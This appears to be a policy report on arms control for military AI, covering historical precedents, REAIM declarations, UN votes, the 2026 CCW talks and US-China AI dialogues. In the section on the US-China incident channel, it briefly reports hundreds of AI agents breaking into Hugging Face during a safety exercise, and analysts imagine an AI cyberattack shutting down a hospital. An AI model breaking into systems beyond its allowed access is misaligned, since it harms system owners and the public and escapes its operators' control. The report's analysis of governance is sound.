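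Existing rules also barely cover machines without crews. In December 2016 a Chinese ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the drone's launch vessel was trying to recover it, and China kept it for five days. A closer precedent for the imagined drone at the border is a 1989 American-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which restricted lasers that could injure people or damage equipment. That might not include a range-finding laser that only frightens a tank crew, so a new rule would have to cover signals that look like an attack as well as those that do damage.

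### Promises that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause only in 1992.

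The programme's secrecy also made the public less safe, because the authorities misled people about the cause of the deaths and foreign experts could not help. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. A ban on a type of targeting software could fail in the same way, because military AI is also hard to inspect.

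The Vienna Document, which European states, the United States and Canada adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, commits its members to share information about their forces, announce large exercises and accept some inspections. In early 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded within weeks. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces.

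These measures reduce misunderstanding, so they could not stop a government that had already decided to attack. War on the Rocks suggests that a departure from agreed behaviour can still serve as an early warning. Russia's silence in 2022 was a warning of sorts, though Western intelligence agencies had already seen the preparations. An AI agreement could provide the same limited warning if one side suddenly stopped reporting incidents or attending meetings.

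In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through hacking to help its own companies. FireEye, an American security company, reported the next year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But it dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. There are other possible explanations for the decline: the United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, China was reorganising its military, and its hackers may have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the deal.

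The agreement may still have helped for a while, especially since Washington was threatening sanctions when China signed it. But compliance was hard to judge because the agreement banned spying for profit while allowing it for national security. An investigator who found a Chinese hacker in a jet engine company's network also had to know who would use the stolen files. A rule that let AI advise on targets but not choose them would be similarly hard to check, because an outsider would have to know what the officer did with the advice.

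### Whether only the successes survive

Sceptics can object that historians remember the measures that worked. The hotline is famous partly because no nuclear war followed it. But there was also no nuclear war between 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and 1963, when the hotline was set up, so the absence of war alone is poor evidence that the hotline helped.

Including known failures reduces the bias but does not remove it, because proposals that governments rejected in private leave little trace. China's request for locks is public mainly because Agnew and Hecker talked about it, and there may have been dozens of similar proposals. The share of successes among the cases above is therefore not a reliable estimate of a future AI agreement's chance of success.

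These cases can support narrower comparisons. Washington treated two similar needs for the locks differently, and the number of Chinese intercepts changed while the rules stayed the same. Both comparisons suggest that political leadership mattered more, and the technical measure less, than a list of successes would suggest. The Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests the opposite, because it kept working after relations had soured. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the two navies involved had spent years frightening each other and wanted to stop.

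### Conditions for military AI

The measures with the best records dealt with accidents that both sides feared, and required neither side to give up an important advantage. Each side could also quickly see a breach by the other, as a captain can when another ship points its guns at his. The table applies these conditions to three uses of AI. The entries are judgements, and secret programmes could change some of them.

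| Condition | Drones near a rival's forces | Software that drafts intelligence reports | AI in nuclear early warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides fear the same accident | Yes | Partly, when an error could lead to a clash | Yes |
| Cooperation gives away little | Yes for rules of movement, no for recognition software | Yes for checking procedures, no for reports | Only for general principles |
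| A rival can see a breach | Often | No | No |

Drones operating near a rival's forces are the best candidates for a similar agreement. It could set how close they may fly, which signals they must send and when they must not use a laser. The other side could observe most of this without seeing the software. But it could not tell whether a breach was deliberate or caused by a programming mistake or a lost connection, so the agreement would need to give each side a quick way to ask the other.

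If intelligence software made an error, a rival would see only the consequences, such as armed men preparing to board its ship. The two governments could compare checking procedures, but neither would know whether the other's analysts followed them. An accident would be worst in early-warning systems, but governments can share the least about these systems because data on false alarms would reveal what the sensors miss. A hotline helps with a false alarm only if officials use it before they act on the alarm.

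The condition the two governments control most is regular contact between the people who run the systems, but China's suspension of the maritime talks shows how easily they give it up. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting through much worse years. The maritime talks would be a sensible place to negotiate a rule for drone encounters, because the American and Chinese navies already use them to discuss how ships and aircraft behave.

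## What UN votes and summit declarations show

The Incidents at Sea Agreement had two parties, and both wanted their ships to stop colliding. Most attempts to agree on rules for military AI have involved dozens of governments, many of which own no autonomous weapons. Since 2023 these attempts have produced three summit declarations, a separate declaration led by the United States, a series of UN resolutions and a plan to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, none of which legally requires militaries to test their systems.

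Each set of three figures in the table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December. Both decide by majority, and their resolutions on these subjects are recommendations.

| Text and date | Legal force | Testing and reliability | Support | United States | China |
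| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Political | Warns against adopting AI without enough testing | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Led it | Did not endorse |
| Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Recommendation | No test requirement | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained |
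| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Political | Safeguards against malfunction and bias | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Recommendation | No test requirement | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Assembly on military AI, December 2025 | Recommendation | Arranges talks, sets no standard | 167–5–5 | Against | For, or absent |
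| Assembly on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Recommendation | Lists technical failures as dangers | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Political | Risk assessment, robust testing, training | 45 states, 35 at first | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| First Committee on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Recommendation | No test requirement | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |
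| CCW mandate, November 2026 | Procedural | Left to the future instrument | Consensus | Joined | Joined |

The texts that cover testing in the most detail have the fewest supporters. Nearly 60 states joined the Political Declaration, while 167 voted for a resolution that mainly set up a discussion.

### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, held in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a short Call to Action. It acknowledged that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause harm by accident if they adopt it without enough research and testing. It did not say how to choose between testing and rushing, which is the same choice the states faced in the worked game.

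China endorsed the 2023 REAIM summit text and declined only the 2024 one, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Reuters also reported China's endorsement in 2023. A later Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), leaves China out of the endorsements at both summits, but it seems to mix up the two.

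The Blueprint for Action, from Seoul in September 2024, was more specific. It called for safeguards against malfunctions and for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not.

At the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. The text, Pathways to Action, has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. It also encourages states to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what to withhold. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed at first. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.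 The signatories include Britain, France, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel.

Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty over relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned and that momentum had faded. Because the politics and the text changed at the same time, it is hard to tell which deterred more governments from signing.

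The text was concrete only compared with the earlier ones. RSIS notes that it left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. The text also doesn't define "robust" testing. An army could fly the imagined drone 50 times in summer, miss both the snow problem and the loose connector, and still claim to have followed the text.

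### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI during the Hague summit, and states endorsed the revised version released that November. Under that version, states should test the safety and effectiveness of military AI within clearly defined uses and throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its safety features have not deteriorated. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

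Defining the uses would help most with the imagined drone. An army would have to decide whether it meant to use the drone in snow, and then either test it there or keep it out. But no outsider checks the definition, and the declaration sets no pass mark for the tests. The first version also asked states to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped that request.

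American officials preferred a declaration to a treaty on autonomous weapons because they feared that a treaty would hamper useful technology in the countries that obeyed it and would not cover dangerous AI outside weapons (Breaking Defense, 2023). The second concern looks reasonable after the ship incident, which no weapons treaty would have covered.

The declaration's present status is unclear. In its *Explanation of vote* at the First Committee in November 2025, the United States supported its "gold standard" claim by citing the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles, but did not mention the declaration. The omission does not amount to a withdrawal, but a government that still valued the declaration would probably have cited it, since it was the clearest case of other countries accepting American standards.

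### Votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it and China abstained. By 2025 the Assembly was urging CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the United States was one of six states to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The October 2026 draft asked CCW members to begin negotiating. The five states that opposed it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*.

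The 163 states that voted in favour supported negotiations on an instrument, which could be non-binding. The headline of a German report copied in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* overstates this by saying that 163 states want a ban. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument, so at least 33 of the states that voted yes are not on its list. It counts just over 70 that are ready to negotiate from the existing draft. Before the November conference, only seven states formally proposed finishing a treaty within a year.

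The resolution on military AI in general is better evidence of a change in American policy, because the United States voted against it in 2025 after voting for a similar text in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between the two votes. China was not among the ten states that opposed the 2025 text or abstained, so it either voted for it or missed the vote.

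The third subject, AI in nuclear command, divided states more than the first two. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists malfunctions, intrusion, invented output and automation bias among the ways AI could contribute to an accidental launch. It demands human control over the whole nuclear command, control and communications system. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Nine states voted against it and China was not one of them, so China must have abstained.

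A vote against the resolution is consistent with wanting humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The resolution cites the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping that decision in human hands, and a similar French and British policy, yet France and Britain voted against it. The resolution asks for more than the Biden-Xi statement, which covers only the decision itself. A government could sincerely keep that promise and still refuse to discuss how it uses AI to sort radar data.

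### What the CCW's experts agreed

The Assembly can only ask CCW members to negotiate. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017, and in 2023 it received a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature (United Nations, 2025). No part of the group's draft had consensus until all of it did (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). A state could therefore accept a paragraph and still use it as a bargaining chip months later.

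WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned other delegations against a "consensus spree" of deleting whatever anyone disliked. On the final day, 4 September 2026, diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters that American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The group did adopt a text, summarised in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

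It covers weapons that identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, but not attacks in which a person has chosen the specific target and time. States should operate such weapons under responsible human command, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to the machine. They should limit the kinds of target and the duration and area of operation, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and users who trust the machine too much.

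These measures are aimed mostly at safety. A limit on the area could have kept the imagined drone away from the disputed border. The snow and the loose connector would be harder to catch because, according to the report in HeadTopics, the final text omitted traceability, predictability and reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross says a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably was dropped despite wide support. The text also does not cover AI that only suggests targets, such as Lavender.

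### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and its members had to decide what to do with the experts' text. The United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol (a treaty added to the CCW) within one year. A compromise in the conference papers called for a protocol by 2028.

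*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the compromise changed over the following days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates reportedly said in private.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
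| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

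Russia reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It had already blocked the agenda on Monday, and the conference never adopted one. Because one objection was enough to stop a decision, each Russian refusal forced the majority to choose between weaker wording and no mandate. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had just a 1% chance of rejecting a given word, there would be a 72% chance that at least one rejected it. In practice, governments consult each other and bargain, but some came to Geneva to prevent a treaty.

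Under the final decision, the experts will meet for ten days a year and are to report in 2028. They must also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and agree on that by consensus too. Their 20 days over two years are fewer than the 25 that the seven states had wanted in 2027 alone.

The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text and got neither, so Løvold's claim that it and Russia got what they had sought is a little too simple. The majority kept its 2028 deadline, and the experts now have to write an instrument rather than a list of elements. Any party can block a binding instrument by objecting, although Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to one was "still open", A News reports.

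Governments at the Geneva talks did not split into clear camps for and against a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia filibustered while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. It lists European states among those willing to have a new protocol, but Germany and France among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Germany's statement in HeadTopics explains this apparent contradiction, saying that the country was ready to negotiate a binding protocol if everyone agreed to one, but would also accept something else.

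China also never had to show how far it would accept binding rules. The HeadTopics report names the United States, Russia and Israel as the states that reject such rules on principle. The Guardian lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, and Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* repeats this without separate evidence. The claim is plausible, since China had said as early as 2018 that it would support a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But while Russia was blocking the word "negotiate", China could appear open to a treaty without having to accept any limits. The United States also never had to say whether it would have accepted the text on the screen at two in the morning.

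### Why Washington objects

When the United States explained its 2025 vote on a UN resolution on military AI, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called the resolution a step towards a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces, and said that UN decisions on AI would violate sovereignty and stifle innovation.

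This was a strong reaction to a resolution whose main practical step was three days of informal talks in Geneva. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the talks could lead to. On autonomous weapons, the Assembly went from collecting opinions in 2023 to calling for negotiations in 2026. A government that opposes a treaty might sensibly vote against early talks that could lead to one. But the Assembly cannot impose a treaty on the United States, which also has a veto in the CCW.

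The American case against binding rules on autonomous weapons is more practical. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that existing humanitarian law already applies, that nobody has shown a need for new bans, and that autonomy used well can reduce the danger to civilians. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, relaying Newsweek's account of the paper, adds the argument that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. The United States also argued in the paper that states could update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, much as Simmons-Edler and colleagues hope to do with voluntary standards.

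The argument about speed is only partly convincing. The United States proposed to finish the first version of its non-binding rules by the end of 2029, a year later than the rival proposal for a protocol. But a protocol also needs time for ratification. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and took effect in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would bind its first members in 2031. Still, states can follow a treaty before it enters into force, and they are never obliged to follow a non-binding text.

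The United States already opposed a treaty before Trump returned to office. In early 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense that it was not the right time to start negotiating one. Biden's government still voted for resolutions and recruited other countries for its own declaration, while Trump's government opposes a treaty and votes against the resolutions too. A future president could easily reverse the votes, but a change of party alone would not bring American support for binding rules.

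### China's support for the UN and its narrow definition

China presents itself as defending the forum that Washington rejects. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that China called for stronger multilateral arms control at the UN in October 2026. Three weeks later, China abstained on the resolution about autonomous weapons.

Its definition of the weapons it would ban helps to explain how it can do both. In a paper for the CCW in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

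- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expect.

Observers usually read the list as covering only weapons that meet all five conditions. Hardly any weapon would, and few generals would want one that did, since a weapon nobody can stop might attack its own side. The law of war already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The imagined drone selects its own targets, but it recognises tanks and its operator can recall it, so it fails at least two of the five conditions and China could call it acceptable. The same goes for Harpy, which attacks only radars.

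A protocol based on this list would let China support a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build. The text the CCW's experts adopted in September uses a much broader description that would include the drone. This may be why China abstains on resolutions that point towards negotiating from that text, although the abstentions alone don't show the reason.

China's statement at A Coruña was similarly general. According to a foreign ministry account translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the delegation's leader, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He said China would keep bringing AI into its forces but would not join an arms race. Geopolitechs also summarises an article on why China did not sign, by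 Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, a city newspaper run by the Communist Party. Jin writes that the principles were vague, that they could lock in the Western lead, and that China needs room to develop military AI because it is catching up. His article is not an official explanation, but the last reason fits a government that expects its position to improve.

Jin also says both powers have a reason to refuse because neither can verify what the other does with military AI. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, also used at the summit. The reason is weaker when a text calls for testing and training, which an army has its own reasons to want.

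### Whether a declaration matters without the leading powers

One can argue that these texts are empty. The states that voted against negotiations in October include several with the most experience of autonomous weapons in war. Neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña text, and the 45 signatures from other countries change very little about the rivalry between them.

Defenders of declarations reply that the most powerful states often adopt standards after others have set them. The best precedent in the CCW is the ban on blinding lasers. China was marketing such a weapon during the 1995 talks but joined the ban in 1998, and the United States joined in 2009. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties. AI may offer another example. In September 2024 China declined the Seoul text, which included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi accepted a narrower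 version of the clause in his statement with Biden.

Neither case strongly supports expecting a similar outcome on AI weapons. Blinding lasers had limited military value, so states lost little by giving them up, and the injuries would have been easy to recognise. The nuclear statement came out of direct talks between two presidents, and American, British and French officials had been using similar wording since 2022, so the Seoul text may have had no influence on it.

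The landmine ban shows how hard it can be to restrain the use of a weapon that states find useful. A group of governments negotiated the ban in 1997 outside the CCW, where consensus had failed. Most states joined, but Russia, China and the United States never did. In 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed the ban amid reports that several parties to the treaty planned to leave, including countries near Russia that had come to expect a war.

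The REAIM record so far is also evidence against the defenders' view that declarations draw in holdouts over time. China stopped endorsing the declarations after 2023, and the United States stopped after endorsing two. However, three summits in three years is a short record, and the United States took 14 years to join the blinding laser ban.

Declarations could still make weapons safer through the 45 states that signed. These include Ukraine, which is fighting with AI-equipped drones, and Turkey and South Korea, which export weapons. If Turkey required its manufacturers to test drones in unfamiliar conditions, its customers would get safer drones whatever Washington and Beijing signed. American companies that sell to European armies might also have to meet European test standards. So far these effects are only possibilities. They would be realized if several signatories wrote the testing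 principle into purchase contracts and a manufacturer from a country that had not signed changed its product to win the order.

Supporters of a treaty face a similar choice about where to negotiate. They could leave the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate by majority vote. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. A treaty made outside the CCW would probably be stricter than anything Russia would accept. But, as the Netherlands has pointed out, all the major military powers belong to the CCW, and a treaty made elsewhere would have to start without several of them. If neither the United States nor China joined, the treaty would be less useful in addressing their rush to put AI into service than a weaker procedure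 that both followed.

### Votes and conduct

Each state's vote counts equally in a roll call. Burundi is not known for military AI, but its vote against the 2025 resolution on the subject counted as much as any supporter's vote. The result of 163 to 5 in October 2026 measures how many governments wanted negotiations, not what share of the world's autonomous weapons they own.

A vote also doesn't show how a government tests its own weapons. The United States votes against UN texts on military AI but has published more detailed test rules than most of the states that support those texts. Its vote on military AI changed between 2024 and 2025, while its directive on autonomous weapons stayed the same. China's record is even harder to interpret because it has endorsed one declaration, declined to endorse three and abstained on most of the resolutions, and its army's test results are secret.

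Diplomats usually cast these votes, and the officers who decide when a drone is ready for service may never read the text. To link a declaration to conduct, a researcher would have to find an army that changed a test procedure or a contract after its government signed, and show that it had not already planned the change. Armies publish few documents detailed enough to show this. The direct statements Washington and Beijing have made to each other, and the weapons they have since bought, are therefore a better guide to the rivalry than their UN votes.

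## What US-China talks and military programmes show

At a Washington summit that ended on 25 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Five days later Defence Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The two decisions are compatible because the summit's published results put no limit on what either military may build. Almost nothing else the two governments have said to each other about military AI sets such a limit either.

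### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were about to promise to keep AI out of drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American team, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. American officials said beforehand that they would not bargain over export controls. According to the accounts each government published afterwards, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

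The nuclear statement followed on 16 November 2024, when the two presidents met in Lima. It is the best documented of their AI pledges, because both governments included it in their written accounts. Neither government was known to be planning to let software decide on a launch, so neither had to cancel anything to make it. The American account also includes a line that military AI should be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase each military can interpret as it likes.

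### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump showed little interest in new AI rules before the September 2026 summit. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams had already discussed AI the previous weekend, which probably explains why both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange.

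The table compares the two governments' accounts of each meeting. The September wording comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and from the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
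| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Protested against restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
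| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (spoken, not written) | AI "always remains under human control" |

Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence". The term usually means AI far beyond human ability, which would exclude the imagined drone and the chatbot behind the ship report. For now the difference is only in the label, but an official who wanted to avoid discussing a drone accident could say that the drone was not superintelligent. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and its own text kept "AI".

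Neither government has said what would count as an incident or how much it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Analysts interviewed by VOA, the American state broadcaster, expected the channel to deal mostly with civilian systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Such a break-in had already happened in the United States in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the trigger could be an accident that causes serious harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

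Triolo said each government would first need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know about the incidents it is supposed to share. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to the channel. Sisson, also interviewed, said that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

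The false report about the Chinese ship would not have met these standards, because no software had escaped anyone's control and officials stopped the boarding before anyone was hurt. Washington would also have had to tell Beijing voluntarily that it had nearly seized a Chinese vessel, which would have been awkward.

A clash between armed forces would more naturally be handled through military channels. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Their working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's account of the meeting, as reported in Global Times, covers misunderstanding and miscalculation but does not mention AI. The AI channel may end up without military officers, and the military channel without AI specialists. The two sides would need both groups to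 handle an incident such as the imagined drone pointing its laser at a tank crew.

### One promise in three versions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that would permit quite different things.

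| Bessent's words | Could the imagined drone choose and attack a tank by itself? |
| --- | --- |
| Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | No |
| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Probably, since destroying one tank is hardly a major action |
| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Yes, once a person has launched the operation |

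Even the strictest version asks only that people be involved, as they were when Patriot shot down the Tornado.

The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. Xi had said almost the same at the White House in September, so the article records no new commitment.

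No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*).

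Bessent was in the American delegation and probably did hear something like what he described, since Xi could easily have agreed to a sentence close to his usual formula. But a treasury secretary does not command troops, and what he says in a television interview is not an order to American officers. Both governments' accounts of Lima included the pledge, so anyone who doubted it could check. After Shenzhen, China could deny having made the promise, and nobody could show otherwise.

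The three-way meeting with President Putin that day did produce a text. The leaders repeated in it that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. Reagan and Gorbachev used the same sentence in 1985.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had understood the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting there. If the two governments meant that meeting, the exchange took place, because the presidents talked about AI.

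The analysts who spoke to VOA hoped for more substantial talks, in which each side would share information about recent incidents, safety practices and its view of the risks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The published accounts of Shenzhen do not mention such a session, a delegation or an agenda, but officials sometimes meet quietly and may have done so in this case.

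The incident channel was apparently not ready either. In the same speech, about a week before the summit, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it.

### What each side has spent and built

The two countries' military AI programmes are harder to compare than their statements, because neither government publishes a total for AI and outsiders count different things in each country.

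| Measure | United States | China | Comparable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All military spending in 2024, estimated by the Swedish institute SIPRI | $997 billion | $314 billion | Roughly |
| AI spending around 2020 | $5 billion for research, estimated by Bloomberg Government | More than $1.6 billion a year, estimated from contracts | No |
| Request for autonomy in the 2026 budget | $13.4 billion | Nothing published | No |
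| Uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters | Two prototypes first flew in 2025 | Several types in a Beijing parade in September 2025 | Partly |

The Chinese figure in the second row comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, a Georgetown University study of PLA contracts. It leaves out secret purchases, so the true figure was probably higher. The American $13.4 billion covers more than AI. It includes about $9.4 billion for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, so much of it pays for airframes and engines, while a separate line for AI and automation technology was only about $200 million. The American figure is eight times the Chinese one, but this ratio doesn't measure the gap in military AI spending, because the American figure is largely for drones, the Chinese one is for software contracts, and the two are six years apart.

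In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. According to press reports, the programme had delivered only hundreds of systems by the deadline.

Engineering and procurement problems slowed Replicator down, not any promise Washington had made to Beijing. Reliability was one of them. In the summer of 2025 Reuters reported on a US Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another rammed it and flew over its deck while officials tried to fix a software fault.

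The Pentagon has moved faster with software. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven targeting software from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. In July it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

China's programmes are visible mainly through parades, manufacturers' claims and tenders. The September 2025 parade included large underwater drones as well as the uncrewed jets, but those on display could have been anything from mock-ups to systems in service. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a vehicle that it said could carry out combat support autonomously using DeepSeek's AI. Reuters described the vehicle that October in an investigation of PLA tenders and patents, but could not confirm how many such products were in use.

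It is therefore easier to compare the kinds of military AI each side has deployed than the amounts. American forces have used AI to help pick targets in wars, while China has had no combat in which to find its systems' faults. But China has a very large civilian drone industry, which could matter more in a long war than the number of prototypes either side has today.

### The contest over chips

Large AI models need advanced chips, and American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep these chips from China. The Commerce Department mentioned military decision-making and autonomous military systems when it explained the controls at the time, so they were openly part of the military rivalry.

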